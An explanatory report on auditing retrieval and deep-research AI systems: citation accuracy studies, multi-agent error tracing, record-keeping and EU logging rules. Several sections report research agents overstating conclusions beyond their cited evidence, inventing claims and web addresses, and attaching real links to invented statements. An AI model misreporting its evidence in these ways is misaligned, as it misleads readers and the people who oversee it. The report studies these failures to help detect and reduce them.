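Agentic search improves transparency when somebody already knows that an answer is wrong. The staff can follow the queries to where the search went wrong, and can often reword the document it missed. Agents can also record what they rejected. The instructions in *Explore Before Committing* (2026) require an agent to list its evidence, the candidate answers it rejected and why, and, if the evidence is insufficient, the conditions it couldn't settle. A ranked list doesn't include such reasons, though the agent's account of its reasons may be inaccurate.

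The same freedom makes it harder to know whether the agent missed something. An agent's parametric knowledge affects which passages it retrieves as well as how it reads them, so it also affects what the log leaves out. In a fixed pipeline that searches with the user's own words, parametric knowledge can affect only how the generator reads the passages. The agent's log may also be too long to read. Agents in *LiveBrowseComp* could take up to 250 steps, with up to ten results per web search, so one question could produce as many as 2,500 results.

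Operators can get some of the benefit of both designs by having the software search for the user's exact words before the agent takes over. If this search is left to the agent, the agent may skip it. In early experiments for CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), agents given both an index and local files skipped the index whenever a bug report named specific files, so the tester had to instruct them to use it. In the library, a BM25 search for "How long can I keep a book?" would put D1 in the context before the agent could search for "14 days".

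## Tracing claims in long research reports

A patient reader can follow the log of an agent that ran a few searches, but a deep-research system may run a hundred or more and then write a report of many pages, with links throughout. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these systems from agents that search for a single fact, because the main difficulty in deep research is reconciling what many sources contain. Most deep-research systems divide the work among several agents, so the model that writes a sentence in the report may never have received the page it cites.

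### From web page to final sentence

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems: Nvidia AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three divide the work into the same roles:

- A searcher shortens the pages that a search engine finds into extracts or summaries.
- A researcher reads the searcher's results and writes notes.
- An orchestrator hands out the research tasks and turns the results into a report.

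Suppose the library orders a report on its lending rules, and the searcher extracts D1 and D2 correctly. The researcher writes, "The limit rose from 14 days to 21 (D1)", without citing D2, the only source for the old limit. The orchestrator rewrites this as "Borrowers gained an extra week", with no citation. The sentence is true, but a reader can't trace it to either document.

Hirsch and colleagues sort such errors into four types.

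| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's inputs don't fully support its sentence | "Borrowers had asked for longer loans" |
| Uncited input reliance | The agent relies on a statement that reached it without a citation | The notes give the old limit without a source, and the report repeats it |
| Uncited output | The inputs had citations but the sentence has none | "Borrowers gained an extra week" |
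| Insufficient citations | The sentence lacks some of the citations it needs | "The limit rose from 14 days to 21 (D1)" |

Later agents can also pass on an error while doing their own work correctly. In one AI-Q run, the searcher wrote that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and allied partners, which none of the retrieved pages stated. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator summarized the note accurately, so the invented claim reached the reader with those links attached. In another run, the researcher made up commands for a Google cloud service, and the orchestrator reworded them as general advice, which made them harder to recognize as invented.

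A claim can lack a proper source for other reasons too. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on sources they found early and overlook later ones that disagree, and agents that fill gaps in a report from parametric knowledge. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims in chatbots' answers were supported only by pages that the search returned but the chatbot didn't cite.

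Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested handovers in isolation. They passed short claims through five small open models in turn, asking each to write a concise summary for the next. The share of claims that kept their original meaning fell from 94% after the first model to 31% after the fifth. When one model did all five steps, the average share fell less, from 75% to 63%. More than half of the loss in the mixed chain happened when Mistral 7B took over, so the loss depends on the models as well as the number of handovers.

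### How often the cited page supports the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues audited 14 models with 130 research questions. The published success rates are all multiples of 1/30, so each model may have answered only about 30 of the questions. For each cited sentence, the researchers checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

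For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the share of claims that the cited pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49%. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. The table gives the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

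| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The share fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute this to information overload. Most of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150 calls. The published figures have no margins of error, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

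A report with a lower percentage of supported claims can still contain more of them. If a report based on two calls contained 10 claims and one based on 100 calls contained 100, then at GPT-5.4's rates the short report would have about 8 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, while the long report would have about 37 and 63. The long report would give the reader more supported information but much less reason to trust any particular claim.

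The scoring method also affects these figures. A language model judged whether claims were supported, and the researchers adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but they give no error rate. They also counted a claim as unsupported when the judge was uncertain. That is reasonable when the page is unclear, but it lowers the score of the model that wrote the report when the uncertainty comes from the judge's own limitations.

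The rule for matching citations to sentences may matter more. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues also apply it to every uncited sentence before it. Consider this passage: "The old limit was 14 days. Many borrowers found it too short. The limit is now 21 days (D1)." D1 supports only the last sentence, so the passage scores one out of three. If the writer meant D1 to cover only that sentence, the citation is correct and the other two sentences lack one, but the score doesn't distinguish missing citations from wrong ones.

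### Why an earlier audit found much higher rates

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported far better results for four deep-research products. The cited pages supported 78% of statements for OpenAI's product, 81% for Google's, 84% for xAI's Grok and 90% for Perplexity's. Two Claude models with ordinary web search reached 94%, but one of Perplexity's search models reached only 39%.

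The two audits pair statements with sources differently. Du and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract each statement with the URL cited for it, and counted a fact only once if a report repeated it with the same source. They had no fixed rule that also applied a citation to the uncited sentences before it. In a hypothetical example of how much such a rule could matter, 80% of sentences with their own citation pass, as do 30% of the uncited sentences before them. An even mix of the two would score 55%, close to the middle of the range that Onweller and colleagues found.

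The studies also tested different systems: Du and colleagues mostly used finished products from 2025, while Onweller and colleagues put newer models into their own research agent. Scoring the same reports by both methods would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring. The backward rule is a weaker explanation for the fall as tool calls increased, because the researchers applied it at every depth. It could contribute only if longer searches also led the models to write more uncited sentences before each citation.

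### Which agent made the mistake

To find where an error began, Hirsch and colleagues start from an unsupported sentence in the final report and work backwards:

1. They compare the sentence with everything the orchestrator received.
2. If the orchestrator added something or lost a citation, they attribute the error to it and stop.
3. Otherwise they find the text that the orchestrator used, and repeat the test on the agent that wrote that text.

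GPT-5 mini makes the judgements. It chose the same label as people did for 76% of 50 test sentences.

Citations supported 59% of the statements that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 29% in MS-Agent's and 7% in TrajectoryKit's. Some of MS-Agent's missing support was avoidable, because it cited internal notes that readers can't open, such as "Note: 02e74b".

The table shows how often each AI-Q agent made a mistake in a sample of its work, and what share of the final report's errors was traced to that agent.

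| AI-Q agent | Output with a mistake | Share of final errors |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one document | 4% | none |
| Searcher, summaries of several documents | 62% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 71% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 31% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator was less error-prone than the researcher, yet the tracing assigned it 84.7% of the final errors. This is partly because much of the researcher's text never reaches the report, and partly because the tracing stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing assigns the error only to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator would therefore prevent fewer than 84.7% of the errors, because some of the researcher's mistakes would still reach the report.

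About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. All three systems had their lowest error rates, from 1% to 15%, when condensing a single document. However, AI-Q's researcher runs on a much smaller model than its orchestrator, so the comparison can't separate the difficulty of a role from the ability of its model.

These results suggested two fixes for AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts from the pages they cited. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Over 50 questions, each fix raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points, from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the instruction, without lowering report quality. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or about twice as large. Precision also rose, from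 88% to 94% and 91% respectively.

### Links to pages that never existed

Some citations cannot be checked against a claim because their web addresses do not open. In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the addresses cited by ten models and agents (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*) and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. They searched for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified it as invented if the archive had no copy from any date. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented. These rates could be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also count as invented.

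The two deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The gap comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep-research addresses and invented 13.3% of its addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, and most of its dead links pointed to pages that had once existed.

Dead links are one of the easier faults to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links, the share of dead addresses in their answers fell below 1%, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because websites blocked it. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program also can't check whether a page that opens supports the claim.

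### Newer models that overstate their evidence

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) tested several successors to the models in these audits. It looked for "smoothing", which means drawing conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole supports. One report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on uneven data from different institutions, but the evidence showed only that it reduced the problem.

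The researchers had one agent search every cited document for evidence supporting each main conclusion, and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judging model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one set of 65 research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading. The figure was 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The judge may be too strict, since a human annotator agreed with it on only 62% of the conclusions it scored 3 or above.

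These rates don't show whether cited pages support more claims than they did in May, because the study measures something different. A conclusion can have a supporting citation and still leave out a result that limits it.

The agents seldom read their sources in full. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts, typically 585 characters long, which may not include a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had each model write its reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

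| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Added instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the overstated conclusions, far more than either did alone. The models apparently needed both the limiting evidence and a reason to mention it.

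### Recording the evidence for and against each claim

Each of these audits covers part of the path from a source to a claim. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet checks the whole path, including whether the source itself is reliable. In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed that research systems record this path as they write. They call the goal claim-level auditability.

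The record is a graph with three kinds of node: sources, reasoning steps and claims. Its links have labels such as "supports" and "contradicts", and each "supports" link has a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose the library's report states that books may be borrowed for 21 days. An ordinary action log might contain:

1. Searched for "loan period" and received D2.
2. Searched for "borrow" and received D1.
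3. Wrote the report.

The claim's own record would contain:

- Claim: "Books may be borrowed for 21 days"
- Supported by: D1, "From January 2026 books may be borrowed for 21 days"
- Contradicted by: D2, "Loan period 14 days, rules of 2019"
- Reasoning: the 2026 rule replaces the 2019 rule

The log shows that the system retrieved both documents, but the reader has to work out which one supports the claim and whether the system detected the conflict. With the claim record, the reader can go straight to both passages and judge whether the reasoning is sound. This saves little work for one claim, but much more for a report with a hundred claims and as many sources.

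Rasheed and colleagues suggest measuring such records in four ways. One of them, soundness, is in effect citation precision. Two more are also ratios:

coverage = claims with a complete path to their sources / all claims

contradiction transparency = conflicts that the system reports / conflicts among its sources

The fourth measure is audit effort, the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. If the library's record left out D2, this one claim would still have perfect coverage and soundness. Only its contradiction transparency would fall, from 1 to 0. Contradiction transparency is also the hardest measure to calculate, because someone first has to find all the conflicts, and 100 sources make 4,950 pairs to compare.

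Rasheed and colleagues expect the overhead to be modest. They argue that automatic checks on a finished graph take milliseconds per claim, and that accepting a short delay while writing takes less work than fixing a bad report later. They did not measure the overhead of building the graph, which is probably the largest part.

The smoothing study gives a rough idea of how much reading it takes to look for contrary evidence. Each of its two agents read every cited document once for each main conclusion. Luna's reports averaged about 7 conclusions and 8 cited documents, so each report took roughly 7 × 8 × 2 readings, or a little over 100. Sonnet 5 cited about 22 documents per report, so each of its reports took about 300. Checking 100 separate statements against 22 documents in the same way would take 4,400 readings and would still miss contrary evidence in documents that the report never cited.

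The evidence collected this way can improve the report as well as help an auditor. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models this evidence to use in revising the report, scores against experts' criteria rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Revising without the evidence raised scores by 0.4 and 1.1 points.

Claim records may also help preserve a claim's meaning across handovers. Cao and Dou repeated their test with a record of each claim's source, evidence and support status. In chains that used one model throughout, 97% of claims kept their meaning after five steps, compared with 63% without the record. Part of the gain may come from the format, because the models now returned each claim in its own labelled field, which encourages copying.

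At each step, the models copied the complete record in 84% to 94% of outputs. If failures at the five steps were independent and nothing repaired them, only about 60% of claims would still have a complete record after the last step. Ordinary software can avoid this loss by storing the source labels and quotations itself and attaching them at every step.

Software can't do the same for the reasoning entry, which a model has to write. Like a citation, the record can be a post-rationalization, so finding out what caused the claim still takes an experiment. A practical compromise would be to keep simple source links for every statement and search for contrary evidence only for conclusions that readers are likely to act on.

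## Who checks the sources, and what a check requires

Claim records and retrieval logs help catch errors only if somebody reads them. Three kinds of people could check the library's service: a visitor who wants one answer, the staff who run it, and an outside auditor such as a regulator.

| Checker | Can usually see | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of one answer | the answer, its citations and any source that opens | the exact passage, its date and any passages that disagree |
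| Organization that runs the system | the store, the questions and its own logs | complete records and a way to rerun them |
| Outside auditor | what the public sees, unless someone grants access | records that the auditor selects, evidence that nobody has altered them, and permission to run tests |

An auditor without special access can check little more than a reader can. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a comparison of AI search engines, lists what an outsider can't observe, including the hidden search queries, the candidate pages, the reranker's scores and the text in the model's context. Its author founded a company that sells software for measuring visibility in AI search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) adds that the pages a system visits can differ from the pages it cites. An outsider can therefore test whether the displayed citations support the answer, but can't find out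 what else the system read.

### How often readers open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the study behind Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. Researchers recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

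The 1% figure may be somewhat low because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. Many searches also don't need checking. But the true rate would have to be many times higher for readers to open a source for most answers.

A low rate of source-checking can be enough when everyone reads the same text. If 10,000 people read an encyclopedia article and 1% open a source, 100 people have a chance to find an error and correct it for all later readers. This works less well for AI answers, because a system may write a new one for each question.

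Even people told to judge accuracy seldom check the references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. Click and hover rates for references stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 12% for clicks and 22% for hovering. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

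People describe themselves as more careful than the click data suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. These results are consistent with the click data, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred would be among the 947. The survey also counted other kinds of checking, such as searching the web separately or asking a friend.

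### How citations affect trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations. The others saw one or five, which were either relevant search results or random links from other participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

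Ding and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that citations raise trust even when they are random. In their regression, valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points and random ones by 0.268 points less, a gain of 0.126. The group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.1 for that gain, so it could easily be due to chance. The regression also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

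The researchers counted a citation as checked if the participant hovered over it, which displayed the web address. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about one in ten. When people had checked random citations, they rated the answers at 7.55, which was statistically no different from their ratings of answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the benefit, or people may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

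*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Reference links, whether valid or invented, increased their trust and their willingness to share the answer. The gain was statistically significant on only three of the nine questions. Links also encouraged some checking, since people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

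In another experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, in some cases with source icons. The icons had little effect, and people rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones (3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5). One incorrect answer gave the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Because nobody could open a source from a screenshot, the experiment tested how people react to seeing source icons and did not measure how much checking the sources would help them.

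These reactions can also influence the models, because developers train them on people's preferences between answers. *Search Arena* (2025) collected such preferences from users of AI search and found that irrelevant citations increased an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A model trained on these choices could learn to add irrelevant citations. But the researchers who compared answers about scientific literature for *SciArena* (2025) preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, so it matters whose preferences developers use.

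### The cost of checking, and sources that can't be checked

If one citation takes three minutes to check, a report with 100 citations takes five hours. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested giving the most important citations the most attention.

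A reader can also check a random sample of citations. If 20% of a report's citations fail to support their claims, a reader who checks ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% fail, the chance is 40%. A sample can reveal a careless report, but it is weak evidence about any particular claim, so a reader who plans to act on a claim should check that claim's source.

Sometimes a reader is willing to check a source but lacks access to it. A medical paper may be behind a paywall, with only its abstract free to read. A company's system may cite a personnel file that the reader isn't allowed to open. In that case, either the system should not have used the file for this reader, or someone with access has to check it for the reader.

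Sources also change. Suppose a visitor receives the answer "21 days (D1)" and the staff raise the limit to 28 days the next morning. If the visitor then opens D1, they will think the service made a mistake. A later edit can also make a wrong answer look well supported, which is worse for an auditor. Showing the quoted passage with its date and keeping the old version solves both problems.

### What a record must hold

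To reconstruct an answer, the staff or an auditor need at least seven things.

| Field | What to keep | Example of what its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Query | the visitor's words and any rewritten version | a rewrite that added "14 days" |
| Store version | every document as it stood at that moment | whether D1 was already in the store |
| Retriever version | the embedding model, index, reranker and settings | why D2 ranked above D1 |
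| Passages as sent | the exact text, in order, after any trimming | a summary that dropped "rules of 2019" |
| Prompt | the instructions and the earlier conversation | an earlier message suggesting "two weeks" |
| Model version | the exact release and its settings | an update between two answers |
| Output | the full answer with its citations | what the visitor actually read |

An auditor can establish what the generator received from the saved prompt and passages alone. To find out what the search missed, the auditor also needs the store and the retriever as they were when the search ran.

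Storage is rarely the obstacle. If one record takes 30 kilobytes, a million take 30 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The store needs only one copy of each document version, however many answers used it.

The auditor should also choose which records to examine, because an operator could pick ones that make the system look good. If 2% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 150 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

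### Why a replay can give a different answer

Replaying an answer means running the system again on the recorded inputs. Even with a complete record, the result may differ, because most systems choose each token partly at random. Even if a system always takes the most probable token, small rounding differences between computers can reverse a near-tie, which may change every later token. The vendor may also have withdrawn the model, and a search of the live web will find different pages.

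The number of references per answer is more stable in some products than in others. Ouyang and Narechania asked each of their nine systems the same 30 questions five times. Claude gave exactly ten references every time, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1 and varied the most. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) treats such variation in AI search as worth measuring in itself, and an auditor can measure it by regenerating an answer many times.

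If the recorded answer is "14 days (D2)" but 20 replays all give "21 days (D1)", the record may be incomplete, or the original answer may have been a rare one. An answer with a 10% chance on each run would be missing from all 20 replays about 12% of the time. An auditor who removes a passage from a saved prompt to test its effect also needs repeated replays, because answers can vary between runs of the same prompt.

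### Limits on what an operator can keep

A complete record can be a serious invasion of privacy. A library visitor who asks to renew a book about bankruptcy reveals something personal. The retrieved passages may contain other people's data or come from documents the auditor has no right to read.

One compromise is to keep the full text for a short time and the document labels and version numbers for longer. Deleting a document from the store then removes its text from the older records too, but nobody can fully reconstruct the answers that used it.

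Operators can also keep a hash, a short code computed from a text. If someone later produces the text, an auditor can compute its hash and check it against the record. The hash can't restore a lost text. It also does little to keep a short text secret, because anyone who has the hash could compute the hashes of "14 days" and "21 days" and see which one matches.

### Tools that make checking cheaper

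Some tools take the reader straight to the relevant words. Anthropic's Citations API, a developer service released in 2025, returns the quoted text with each citation and, for plain-text documents, the positions of its first and last characters. In D1, "books may be borrowed for 21 days" starts after the 18th character and ends at the 51st. Software can confirm that D1 contains those words at that position, which rules out an invented quotation, but not that the words support the claim or that the model used them. If the staff add a word at the start of D1, the positions shift, so the check also needs the right version of the document.

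People seem to like short extracts. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred quotations to bare links because quotations took less effort to check. In a study with eight participants, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* found that its small sets of source sentences contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. When the evidence was insufficient, participants often went back to keyword search.

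Showing people better evidence doesn't necessarily change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an answer to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims in the answer and claims from the papers that the answer left out. In a study, 26 researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with the new interface, but didn't change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and mental effort. An editor who finds an unsupported sentence still has to rewrite it.

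### When one model checks another

Automatic checks can cover every citation at little cost, but the checking model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported and the checker misses a fifth of them. Then 2% of all claims are unsupported but pass the check. If both models learned the same false facts, the checker might miss three fifths of the unsupported claims, which would raise the figure to 6%.

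A model that can't open the sources may react to how the citations look. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of people, who had access to the cited papers, with those of four models, which did not, on 12,249 pairs of answers about science. An answer whose sources were one standard deviation more varied gained 1.8 percentage points with people and 5.2 to 7.5 with the models. An answer with more citations lost 3.5 points with people and 12.8 with one of the models.

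*CompareDR* (2026) tests research reports using agents that look up outside sources. In one case, official documentation confirmed a report's explanation of why a monitoring program uses extra memory. A second agent checks the first agent's assessment in a separate context, which keeps it from simply continuing the first agent's reasoning. If both run on the same model, they can still share errors from training.

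The staff can estimate how many wrong citations a checker catches by planting some. If they attach 50 wrong citations to answers and the checker flags 40, it catches about 80% of such errors, give or take roughly 10 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since a checker that catches every citation to an irrelevant page, such as the opening hours, may still accept a citation to an outdated loan rule.

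### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The high-risk category includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and the courts. It would generally cover a tool that helps judges research the law, but not the library's service.

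This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, starts it on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law (Annex I). Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

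Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention retrieved passages. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and requires logs to include the reference database and any input that produced a match. *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents these as minimum requirements for all high-risk systems, but the Act imposes them only on remote biometric identification.

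The general duty arguably covers the passages that a judge's research tool retrieves, because nobody could trace a risk from overruled cases without knowing which cases the model received. A provider could reply that document labels are enough. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Such a log could show that a model searched for "loan period" without preserving the text it retrieved.

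Checking also depends on how long logs are kept. According to BAUER GROUP's guide, organizations using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, but an error in a court case may take years to be discovered.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. Under the July regulation, it can order operators to give it access to a system and explain it, require them to retain any data it considers necessary, and appoint independent auditors. These powers could cover retrieved passages, but the office can't recover text that the operator has already deleted.
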